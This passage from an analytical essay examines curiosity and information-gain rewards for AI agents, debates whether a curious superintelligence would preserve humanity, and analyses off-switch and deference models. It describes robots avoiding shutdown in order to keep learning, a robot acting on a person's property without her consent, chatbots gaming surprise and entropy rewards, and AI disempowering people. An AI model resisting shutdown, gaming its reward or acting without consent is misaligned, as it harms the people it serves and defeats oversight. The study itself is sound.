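| Learning progress | falls to zero | falls to zero | returns at each change |
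| Compression progress, on a year's record | about 640 bits, once | nothing | about 620 bits, then a little at each change |
| Information gain; KL agent | about 3/(2n) nats after n days | about 3/(2n) nats after n days | up to 2.3 bits at each change |

### Curiosity in training language models

The maze and video-game experiments used small networks that could do little else. Since 2025, researchers have also used curiosity rewards to train language models, mostly on mathematics. A model that earns points for correct answers tends to settle early on a few ways of solving problems and to stop trying others. Dai and colleagues add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising,

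B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(word t | the question and the words before it),

where π is the probability the model gave to each of the T words (strictly, word pieces) that it wrote. They report a gain of about 3 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

Dai and colleagues first tried counting, but most of the model's answers landed in the same few categories, so almost nothing looked new. The surprise bonus has the opposite weakness. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise its score on such measures by writing incoherent text. This is the noisy television problem again, except that the model produces the noise itself. Dai and colleagues guard against this by capping the bonus at a fraction of the reward for the answer itself and shrinking it as training goes on.

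Not all training objectives reward surprise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes Intuitor, which trains a model using its own confidence as the only reward, so the model gets more reward for what it finds predictable.

None of this makes a model's reward depend on how predictable people are. The bonus applies to the model's own answers, and Dai and colleagues' schedule shrinks it by the end of training. Outside training, *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses "curiosity" in a weaker sense, for a phone assistant that looks up instructions when an unfamiliar app leaves it uncertain. These uses are evidence that curiosity rewards are useful, but they are not examples of the first premise.

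### When the discount weakens or fails

The zeros in the table are for an ideal learner with a perfect memory. A system that forgets would keep gaining information about Ana. If it kept only about the last hundred mornings, its gain would settle at around 3/200 nats, or 0.02 bits, a morning. Some designers build in forgetting. Hou and colleagues describe "episodic" bonuses, which reward the agent for whatever it hasn't yet encountered in the current episode, so Ana would be new again at the start of each one. Forgetting helps Ana and Ben equally, and it would protect them less from a more capable system with a better memory.

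Real people also take longer to learn than a choice among four doors. If describing someone takes d free numbers, the gain from the next observation after n observations is about d/(2n), once n is well above d. A person with three thousand such numbers would need a thousand times as many observations as Ana before the gain fell to the same level. This delays the discount but doesn't remove it, and the delay would be shorter for a system that observes people constantly.

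Weak models cause a more serious problem. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, or a model too simple for its subject, can produce the same trap as real randomness. A system that can only count doors cannot tell Cleo from Ben. Under prediction error, she would yield a reward of 2 bits a day because of the system's limitations. Under learning progress, she would soon yield nothing because the error never falls, and the system would treat her as noise.

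The learning-progress reward fades when the system stops improving, even if it still has more to learn. The digital twins that Ahn and colleagues tested had captured only about an eleventh of the stable differences between people. A system that stopped improving at that level would treat the rest as noise. It would neglect people it could not learn to understand as well as those it already understood, which is a wider group than premise 2 describes.

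People who keep changing could renew a learning-progress reward each time they change. Hou and colleagues saw the equivalent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is very hard to explore. The reward declined as the agent got to know the rooms it could reach, then spiked when it reached a part of the game it had never seen. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a corrected curiosity reward that would ignore a television flipping between a few fixed images, but could keep an agent watching forever if the television kept showing new ones. A person who never stopped developing would keep the agent's attention in the same way.

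Cleo isn't quite that person, because her changes follow a rule that an agent could learn: there are six possible orders, and about every four weeks she switches to a new one picked at random. Once the agent had learned this, it could treat her next order like Ben's next door, as the outcome of a lottery whose odds it already knows. The ideal KL agent would do this if one of its hypotheses described the lottery. Her changes keep providing 2.3 bits each only while the agent counts her current order as part of how the world works. To stay interesting to a good enough learner, a person would have to keep changing in ways that didn't fit any rule the learner could find.

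Change doesn't guarantee a person attention either. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put agents in a small grid with two food sources that emptied and refilled unpredictably. An agent could see whether a source held food only by standing on it. The agents whose objective rewarded both information and staying alive spent most of their time around one source, although the other was changing just as much. Hunger explains part of this, so the experiment doesn't test curiosity alone. Still, one changeable person like Cleo nearby may be enough to keep an agent occupied while it ignores another across town.

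### A score for experiences, not for people

All these formulas score something that happens to the agent, whether a visit, a failed prediction or a change in its beliefs. Ana affects the reward only by causing observations. If she lived in a town the agent never visited, she would add nothing to its reward, however little it knew about her. A live feed of Ben's doors would give the agent the same reward as Ben in person.

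Curiosity can produce misleading behaviour, as Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents show. The researchers removed the signal that tells an agent its game is over, so the agents had reason to avoid dying "only if it is boring". They mostly did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. An observer might have concluded that they valued staying alive. Agents driven only by curiosity also scored higher than random play in at least 70% of the Atari games. The researchers attributed this to game designers, who tend to place new sights along the route to success. Human lives are not designed this way, so people may not offer more novelty when they most need help.

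As with the breakfast robot, a low curiosity score therefore gives Ana a low weight only if curiosity is the whole aim or β is too large. Even then, the formula lowers the value of watching Ana live as she does now, which differs from the value of having her around. If the agent bricked up her usual door, she would have to form new habits, and the agent would be rewarded for learning them.

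## Whether a curious AI would keep humanity because it is interesting

Elon Musk and Jürgen Schmidhuber have both argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer for people. Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who proposed the learning-progress reward, has worked on curious programs since about 1990. They disagree about how long an AI would stay interested in people, a question that matters most for those it comes to understand well.

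### Musk's case for a curious AI

Soon after founding xAI, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. His reason was that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (quoted in Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, 2023). He also preferred curiosity to a built-in moral code because someone would have to decide whose morality to use (quoted in Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

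Musk hasn't presented this as a guarantee. Fortune (2025) reported that when he launched xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he wondered aloud whether such an intelligence would be bad or good for humanity. In September 2026, he called the danger of AI "very significant" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*), but he was responding to warnings from staff at rival companies and did not withdraw his own proposal.

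Musk made his fullest statement of this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He reasoned that an AI with xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe, must be curious about everything in it, including where humanity will go. If it eliminated people, it would gain a minuscule number of extra robots, all alike, but lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people developed. Musk said these were only probabilities, but that giving an AI this mission was better than not trying. He also thinks people can't stay in control of machines vastly more intelligent than they are, so the machines' values matter a great deal.

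The argument is strongest in pointing out that leaving Earth's sunlight to humanity would take up very little of the energy available to an AI. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber put the solar energy available in the rest of the solar system at 2 billion times what Earth receives. On that figure, an AI could have reason to keep humanity even if it found other things more interesting, as long as humanity was more interesting than whatever the AI could do with the last two-billionth of its energy.

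Truth-seeking adds little to this argument. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi scientists made real discoveries, so being rigorous about physics doesn't make anyone kind. Musk answered that scientists stuck in a system they can't escape will do physics within it, which explains their conduct but doesn't answer Patel's point. Musk also didn't describe a reward for curiosity. When Patel asked how xAI would stop models from cheating in training, Musk talked about tools for tracing errors inside a model. Grok is therefore not an example of the objective in premise 1, although a system built to Musk's proposal would be.

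### Schmidhuber's two kinds of protection

Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest in people eventually, as his own learning-progress formula implies. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs would be "super interested" in people as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. A year later, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they would lose interest once they did, as anybody does, and would then find other AIs more informative.

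Schmidhuber expects AIs to care less about people as they learn to model them well, but he denies that this would hurt anyone. He thinks AIs will move into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and that their lack of interest will itself protect people. In 2015, in answers collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he compared people to ants. Humans care mostly about other humans, he said, yet they don't exterminate ants, apart from the few that get into their houses.

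An AI's indifference would protect humans only if they were not in its way, and Schmidhuber also finds it inconceivable that a civilisation of AIs would not expand. He conceded to The Hindu that people have accidentally wiped out many species they didn't know existed.

Schmidhuber has since sounded more hopeful. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he expects future AI scientists to be fascinated by how they emerged from civilisation. According to the episode description for Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he thinks this fascination would motivate them to protect life. But an archive might satisfy their curiosity, since it is about history.

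### Better uses for the same matter

Patel asked Musk whether people, even if more interesting than rocks, were as interesting as what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI needs variety as well as numbers, and that many copies of one robot add little. Patel suggested the AI could make a million kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, writing that an AI that cared about variety could make its machines different from each other.

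Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this further on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that a superintelligence would most likely kill everyone. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they say that even an AI that valued interesting minds could almost certainly build more fascinating ones than ours. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they replace "truth" with symmetry, a goal that sounds less noble. They argue that although human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make wheels, an AI pursuing symmetry would have no reason to settle for either, because it could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically.

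*Taking the AI's Perspective* gives a more exact example for Schmidhuber's compression reward. An AI that wants simple explanations for what it sees could build devices that expand a short hidden number, the seed, into a long output that looks random, and then reveal the seed. Under this reward, a year of Ana's doors is worth about 640 bits, once. A device that expands a 30-bit seed into 730 bits is worth about 700 bits when the AI sees the seed. The process takes a fraction of a second and can be repeated with another seed. Yudkowsky raised the objection with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009.

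A designer might close the loophole by rewarding only the discovery of general laws, not of arbitrary facts such as seeds. But Ana's preference for one door is also an arbitrary fact, so the AI would be indifferent to everything particular about her while still being curious about human nature.

Alexander suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something dull would score higher than people. Random noise is more complex than a person by some measures, and the noisy television was a small-scale example of this problem. The least predictable thing about us may also turn out to be how our fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

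Musk's point that keeping humanity would take few resources is the best reply, but its strength depends on how the AI's reward grows with its resources. Suppose each new machine adds less reward than the last, because the AI has already seen most of what machines can produce. The last half-billionth of its energy would then add almost nothing, so people would easily be worth keeping. If the reward instead grows in proportion to the number of machines, as it could with the seeds, Earth's share of the energy would add as much as any other share of the same size. People would then be worth keeping only if they added more reward than the best machines that could replace them.

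Even then, an AI has some reason to keep people, because it can still replace them later but can't undo destroying them. Suppose living people might teach it something that nothing else could, worth a millionth of all it could learn from the rest of the solar system. Since keeping Earth for them means giving up only half a billionth of that total, a one in two thousand chance of learning it would be enough to justify keeping them. This calculation assumes that the AI allows for its own ignorance, and that it can't preserve what people have to teach in a form that takes fewer resources.

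### When interest runs out

Alexander argues that even an AI that found flourishing people interesting would eventually know a lot about flourishing and want to learn something else. He recalls that scientists have kept colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Musk, speculating on the Dwarkesh Podcast that our world is a simulation, said he thinks whoever runs simulations will switch off the boring ones, as people do with theirs. An AI that discarded what bored it might likewise eliminate humanity once it had understood people.

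Under the information-gain formula, each doubling of the time spent watching Ana yields another 1.5 bits. The second year yields 1.5 bits, the third and fourth years together yield another 1.5, and so do the next four years together. But each year of watching still uses the same resources.

One answer is that societies keep changing. If people keep inventing things, an AI's knowledge of them keeps going out of date, and this seems to be what Musk means by watching how humanity develops. Schmidhuber gives evidence against his own forecast when he says that people invent new jobs all the time, and that forty years ago nobody would have predicted that young people would earn a living as video bloggers. But an AI with a better model might have predicted something similar. As with Cleo's changes of order, new jobs would stay interesting only if they didn't follow a pattern the AI had already learned.

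A society can also keep producing surprises when most of its members are predictable. An AI might credit the novelty to inventors and performers and see predictable people like Ana as dispensable. But in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), Schmidhuber says it takes an entire civilisation to build an AI, including the video gamers whose purchases paid for faster computers and the farmers who feed the gamers. On that view, people with regular habits make other people's surprises possible. That would protect them only until the AI could do their work, and an AI that can mine asteroids could probably also farm.

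Even an AI that seems to have exhausted what it can learn from people might keep them, because it may not know what it has missed. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a mind with no love of discovery could still check odd patches of ground when that takes little effort, because they sometimes hide something valuable. But an AI that kept people for this reason could eventually expect too little from further study to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants the tastiest cheesecake and spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying recipes. When the expected improvement becomes infinitesimal, it picks the best recipe and makes only that cheesecake until the end of time.

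The learning-progress reward doesn't include any such allowance, so an AI that got stuck could abandon people long before it understood them.

### Samples, records and simulations

Learning about humanity doesn't require all of humanity. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people estimates a percentage to within about 3 points, whether they come from one city or the whole world. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI preserving brains in amber, or storing a file of how our atoms were arranged and occasionally running a copy of someone in a controlled setting.

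An AI that kept people because they were interesting would first discard those who resemble many others, since a sample of similar people would represent them fairly well. The sample would miss Ana's peculiarities, such as a dislike of coriander that nothing else about her predicts, but a detailed record of her could include them.

However, the only way to find out where some processes lead is to run them step by step. Even very short computer programs can behave like this. If human history is such a process, a rough simulation will get it wrong. This is a good reply to the least computationally demanding of Alexander's possibilities, simulations like the game *SimCity*, whose citizens are little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

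This argument is weaker against a detailed simulation, because the simulation would also run the process. Alexander doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and doubts that the AI would care. Small errors would soon make the simulated history diverge from ours, so an AI that wanted to know what the real humanity will do would have to keep watching it. But both histories would be equally new, and curiosity alone gives the AI no reason to prefer ours.

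Irreversibility gives a curious AI a similarly limited reason to keep humans alive. Musk is right that an AI with only brains in amber would lose humanity's future, because they preserve only the past. But a scan that the AI could restart at any time would keep most of that future available, using almost no resources and without anyone alive in the meantime.

### Studied and provoked

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies seldom benefit. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of laying hens. Farmers who cared mainly about the number of eggs kept hens in miserable conditions because that was cheapest, and the pressure to treat them better comes from people who care about the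 hens themselves.

The replies about novelty and irreversible loss don't answer this objection. If humanity keeps changing, takes a lot of computation to simulate and would be impossible to replace, it makes an excellent research subject, which gives an AI a reason to keep people alive but not to keep them comfortable.

Curiosity can reward an agent for disrupting people's lives. When Ana's usual door is bricked up, the AI may have no idea which of the other three she will adopt. In that case, finding out yields log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is about 270 times what it learns from an ordinary morning after a year of watching her. Blocking one of Ben's doors would probably teach it little, because he would go on choosing at random among the rest. A curious agent that can only watch therefore neglects both of them, but one that can interfere has more reason to disturb Ana than Ben. If the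 agent is rewarded for prediction error, this incentive is permanent, because the agent gains for as long as it keeps her life as disorderly as Ben's.

However, an AI would have no use for an experiment whose result it already knew. If it could predict how Ana would respond to anything it might do, as Orseau and colleagues' ideal agent eventually could, her predictability would make her dull to the AI but would also remove its reason to provoke her.

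Some questions also require the subjects to be left alone. An AI that wanted to see how humanity would develop by itself would spoil the answer by interfering, as a naturalist would by feeding the animals. Musk's question is of this kind, so it gives an AI a reason for restraint, though the AI might need only some people as an undisturbed comparison group. Mowshowitz doubts that leaving people alone would be the best way to get interesting results, or that people would enjoy their lives if an AI optimised humanity to be interesting to it.

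### Simplifying the world in order to know it

Mowshowitz points out that Musk moves between two goals, understanding the universe and seeing interesting things happen. These goals can conflict, because an AI that scored itself on how completely it understood the universe could raise its score by making the universe simpler. Mowshowitz notes that "nowhere" is the easiest answer to the question of where humanity will go.

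Alexander describes how training might produce such a goal by accident. Suppose a company rewards an AI for behaving curiously, and the AI uncovers lost cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It might actually have acquired a desire to know where every atom in the solar system is. Once it was powerful enough, it could satisfy that desire by emptying the solar system. Or it might forbid people to have children, because it isn't curious about children who don't exist yet and they would only complicate matters. Its behaviour in training would fit any of these goals, so the company could not tell which one it had installed.

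An AI rewarded for complete knowledge would reverse the ranking and prefer Ana to Ben, because she is much easier to predict. It could improve its score by locking three of Ben's doors, which would make him more predictable too. But Ana could not rely on the AI's preference for her, because an empty street is even more predictable than she is.

### Keeping a species and keeping a person

Musk's argument is about humanity as a whole. He compared people's prospects with those of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have given protected areas instead. A reserve can maintain a population without keeping every chimpanzee alive. An AI whose goal was to see how humanity developed could likewise let a great many people die, because it would lose far less information if one person died than if everyone did.

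People are also selective about what they conserve. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast public concern for pandas with neglect of the giant earwig. They add that people might alter what they preserve, for example by changing parasitic wasps so that their larvae no longer eat living prey. An AI with a similar taste for preservation might keep a version of humanity that no longer had music or loneliness. It might also breed people to suit its purposes better, as farmers did with chickens.

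Because death is irreversible, a curious AI would have some reason to keep each person alive. If Ana died, it would lose whatever she alone could still show it. But that reason weakens as the AI's model of her improves, and it weakens fastest for people who change least. The irreversibility of death also gives the AI no reason to let her live freely or in good health, unless captivity or illness would spoil what it wanted to observe.

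Musk did not rely on curiosity alone. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would impress on Grok that humanity was its "daddy" and that it should remember to expand human consciousness. If an AI adopted those values, humanity's survival would no longer depend on being interesting. Ana's survival still might, because an AI could greatly expand human consciousness without keeping her.

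## People as sources of information for an agent with other aims

An agent that isn't built to be curious still has reasons to learn about people. A robot that brings breakfast needs to know what each person eats, and a tutor needs to know how each student learns. Information is a means to the agent's other aims, so its value depends on how the agent would use it.

### When a question is worth asking

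The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do at its aims by learning something before it acts. Suppose the agent must choose an action *a*, and the action's usefulness U depends on facts it isn't sure of. If it acts now, the best it can expect is max E[U(a)], the highest average usefulness any action offers. If it first learns which of several answers *e* is true, it can choose the best action for that answer. The value of information is the difference:

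VOI = Σ p(e) · max E[U(a) | e] − max E[U(a)].

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a 1967 proof by I. J. Good that the value of information is never negative, provided that learning does not itself reduce usefulness and that the agent maximises expected usefulness and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. The value is zero when the agent already knows the answer, because that answer then has probability 1 and learning it changes nothing. It is also zero when every answer would lead to the same action.

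Suppose the breakfast robot has to leave each meal outside one of the four doors the night before, and scores 1 if the person comes out there. With Ana, it picks her usual door and succeeds 97% of the time, so asking her is worth 0.03. With Ben, it succeeds 25% of the time, so asking him is worth 0.75 if he chooses his door the night before. Asking Cleo is worth nothing while the robot knows her order. If it knows only that she has just changed to a new one, its best guess is right 40% of the time, and asking her is worth 0.6.

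The robot already has a good model of Ben, but asking him a question every evening is still useful, because the robot needs to know which door will be the right one tomorrow and his habits don't reveal that. Watching him for another year would be worth nothing to the robot, although an agent rewarded for information gain would still get a small reward for it.

These figures measure how much a question helps, not how much a person's breakfast counts. If the robot can't ask anyone, Ana is almost four times as likely to get her breakfast as Ben is to get his.

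### A chatbot that earns points for understanding its user

Wan and colleagues give two reasons why chatbots are poor at adapting to individual users. Training usually scores a conversation only at the end, so the model gets little indication of which early question helped. Large datasets also contain more of some kinds of user than others, so a model can earn a good average score by treating everyone like the majority. The researchers therefore added a reward at every turn for improving a guess about the user's type.

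Their method uses four language models. The chatbot in training talks to a second model, which plays the user. A third scores the finished conversation. The fourth, the user model, reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability b(u) to each type of user. Because the users are simulated, the researchers know the true type, u*, and can reward the chatbot for raising b(u*).

For example, a student might learn best either from stories or from hands-on work, and the user model starts by giving each a 50% probability. The main rewards over a whole conversation are as follows, where b is the model's probabilities before a turn and b′ is its probabilities after it.

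| Reward for one turn | Formula | Total if the user model ends 99% sure of the right style | Total if it ends 99% sure of the wrong style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the true type's probability | b′(u*) − b(u*) | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| Rise in its logarithm | log₂ b′(u*) − log₂ b(u*) | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| Fall in entropy | H(b) − H(b′) | +0.92 | +0.92 |

All three rewards run out once the user model is sure. If the true style's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.95, then 0.99, the first reward is 0.30, 0.15 and then 0.04, and it can add at most another 0.01 after that. If the user model already assigned 99% probability to a returning student's true style, she could add no more than 0.01 to that reward in total. The third model's reward for teaching her well would still be as large as for a stranger.

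In one test, the chatbot acted as a health adviser, questioning a user and then recommending an exercise strategy. It scored only if the strategy fitted the user's profile. It succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after the usual kind, and up to 87.5% with the added reward. Wan and colleagues suspect that the usual training taught the model to link superficial details to strategies it had seen before, which fails with new users.

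The other test used lessons, where adapting to the student is only part of the task. Google's language model Gemini compared pairs of conversations. The rewards based on the true type made lessons fit students' preferences better. Some of the rewards made conversations worse in other respects, but Gemini rated the logarithmic version above ordinary training and every other version.

The entropy reward went wrong because it favors certainty even when the user model is wrong, as the table's last column shows. Chatbots trained on it did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one case, a student had said they preferred stories, but the chatbot insisted on hands-on work. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the chatbot was trying to get the user model to classify every student as the same type.

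Rewarding accuracy fixed this, but it requires knowing each user's true type. Researchers know the types of users they invented, but usually not those of real people. A company that trained on real conversations might therefore find the entropy reward much easier to compute. Types are also coarse. Two students who both prefer stories may differ in ways the types leave out, and the reward would stop at the same point for both.

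### Keeping the bonus from changing the aim

A bonus for learning about users could make a chatbot nosy, so that it went on asking questions when it should be teaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns

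F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward counts for less if it comes one step later. The potential works like height on a hill: an agent gains by climbing and pays the gain back by coming down. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* recalls a bicycle-riding robot whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles and collected the reward for ever without arriving. With a potential, the half of each circle that led away from the goal would have lost what the other half gained.

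The proof is short. With γ = 1, the bonuses over N steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The middle terms cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which behaviour is best. In a task that never ends, discounting makes the final term vanish. But a conversation ends, and Φ(s_N) depends on what the chatbot has done. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the remedy of setting the potential to zero at the last step. The chatbot then loses all the bonus it has gained, much as the parcel robot did.

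The same result holds when the potential depends on an agent's beliefs, so it covers the three rewards in the table. Each reward is the change in a function of b: the true type's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or negative entropy. They fit the theorem exactly when γ = 1 and the potential drops to zero at the end. Without that drop, a chatbot rewarded for the true type's probability could keep up to half a point for finishing the conversation well informed, and might teach a little less to get it.

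Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form can make some worse behaviour score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, a bonus equal to the true type's current probability, given at every turn, would earn a chatbot 0.99 points for each extra turn after it had identified the student, so it would gain by prolonging the conversation. Information gain, the reward VIME uses, also lacks this form, because it rewards any change of belief. A chatbot that moved the user model from 50% to 80% and back to 50% would collect 0.6 bits, although the user model would contain no more information than before.

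Wan and colleagues also tested some rewards that did not meet the theorem's conditions, and these damaged the conversations more than the rewards that did. With a bonus that meets the conditions, the best behaviour is to ask a user something only when the answer would improve the lesson or the advice. The value of information measures that improvement.

### Letting a person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to the question of who decides. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

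Suppose a robot is deciding whether to give away Ana's old piano. Giving it away is worth +1 to her if she would be glad to see it go and −1 if she would be sorry, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would be glad, acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks first, she says yes only when the answer is +1, so asking is worth 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the chance is 0.99, acting is worth 0.98 and asking 0.99, so asking gains only 0.01. In general, if p is the probability that she would be glad, the gain from asking is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The gain is zero when the robot is certain, and if asking then had even a slight drawback, the robot would do better to decide without her.

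The gain from deferring also grows with the stakes. If the action were worth +1,000 or −1,000, deferring at 99% confidence would gain 10. A robot following this rule would keep asking Ana about surgery long after it stopped asking about porridge, roughly as a considerate person would. But the protection shrinks as confidence rises. At 99.999%, deferring on that action gains only 0.01, the same as deferring about the piano at 99%.

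All this assumes that the person always knows what is good for her. If Ana gave the wrong answer a fraction ε of the time, asking would be worth p − ε, which is better than acting only if ε is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer only when it is more likely to be mistaken than she is. If it is 99% confident, even a 2% chance that Ana would misspeak makes asking worse than acting. Neth makes a similar point about a robot that sometimes mishears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

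Randomness therefore gives a person no advantage here. If Ben decided about his piano by tossing a coin, asking him at p = 0.6 would be worth 0.1, half as much as acting without him. This kind of robot gains from answers that reflect what is good for the person. If Cleo's tastes changed the way her doors do, the robot would still have reason to ask her, because it would need her to tell it about each change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person who would almost always press the switch, whatever the robot proposed, gives the robot less reason to leave the switch alone.

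A robot that knows a person's wishes perfectly may still need her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that she may know facts the robot lacks, such as that letters are hidden inside the piano. But deference becomes less secure when the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot helping a perfectly rational person would sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, since it may know something she doesn't. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

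Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is necessary if the robot is to defer to someone who makes mistakes. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants does its job badly, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Uncertainty also isn't always enough. Neth shows that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misleading, and so may an agent that doubts its own ability to update correctly.

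These are models of ideal agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the agents' decision rules. The results therefore describe incentives that a designer might create, and don't predict what a current chatbot will do.

### When the agent could learn first and defer never

The strongest criticism of the off-switch argument is in *Problem of fully updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI. It points out that the robot could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows what they want, and then act without them. This criticism doesn't rely on risk aversion or mishearing.

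Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three things people might want, and that achieving the right one is worth 1 and the others nothing. If it guesses, its expected value is 1/3. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right thing less efficiently and achieve, say, 0.8, so deferring is better than guessing. But if it stays on and learns which of the three is right, it can expect nearly 1. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their result assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

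*Problem of fully updated deference* also considers possible fixes. A designer could make the robot believe that watching people won't reveal what they want. But then the robot would also believe that it learns nothing when they press the switch, so it would have no reason to defer. Or the designer could give the robot doubts that no evidence can settle. The robot would then average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal.

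This does no harm if the robot ends up with the right goal, because nobody would need to switch it off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with the wrong goal, which is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, so it finds out that the colour is red and carries on without them.

The post also prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on the off-switch game. Russell answered that "keep observing" is itself an action that people might object to, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is sure that observing is harmless, it has the usual reason to ask. He added that the robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. Even if they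 had ruled out the true goal, allowing one that differed from it by only 0.1% would still give people 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops asking well before it is certain, once it expects further evidence not to be worth collecting, and that it can foresee when this will happen. He also thinks any rule for learning human values that anyone can currently state would settle on something far from those values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

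Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower question of deference. Russell's reply about harmless watching gives the robot a reason to ask only while it is learning. It is less clear whether the result would be a disaster. Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the assumption that a goal slightly different from ours leads to an outcome slightly worse for us, which may not be true if the goal omits one thing we care about. Yudkowsky's claim covers every rule anyone could state, but he illustrates it without proving it.

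### What Ana loses

Suppose the robot is right about the piano. It gives the piano away while Ana is at work, and she comes home delighted. Premise 1 is false of this robot, because its aim gives full weight to her good however little it can learn from her. But it didn't consult her, and the better it knows her, the more often it will act without consulting her.

Some of the harm is practical. A robot that is 99% sure and makes three hundred such decisions a year will get about three of them wrong. If it never asks, it also gets less evidence that its model of her is out of date. People often find out what they want by having to choose, so a person who makes fewer choices may have fewer settled wishes to predict. A good enough robot could take this into account and ask more often.

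If a helpful robot made no mistakes, it might seem that nothing would be missing. Deciding takes effort, and people are glad to be rid of many of the decisions the robot would take over. Most people, for example, are pleased when a café remembers their usual order, and would find it tiresome if the waiter asked them to confirm it every morning.

Other cases suggest that being able to predict someone's consent doesn't remove the need to ask for it. A surgeon who is certain that an awake patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. A country whose pollsters could forecast a referendum perfectly would still have to hold it. The usual explanation is that a forecast of consent isn't consent. Ana's agreement to give away her piano would make it all right for the robot to take it, but a prediction that she would agree does not. If that is correct, the robot wronged her by taking the piano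 without asking, even though she was delighted.

One reply is that a robot that serves Ana's wishes will ask her about her piano even when it knows what she will say, because she wants to be asked. That handles many cases, but it makes the robot's duty to ask depend on another prediction, about whether she would mind not being asked. Someone who had grown used to a robot running her life might not mind, and few would think that this entitled the robot to give away her things.

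No longer being asked does seem to matter in itself for decisions that are properly a person's own, but hardly at all for choices like what to eat for breakfast. The people a robot models well would be the first it stopped asking. A designer who wants the robot to keep asking them would have to make asking part of its aim, or a rule it follows, because the value of information gives it no reason to ask a question when it already has the answer.

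## Empowerment as the range of what a person could do

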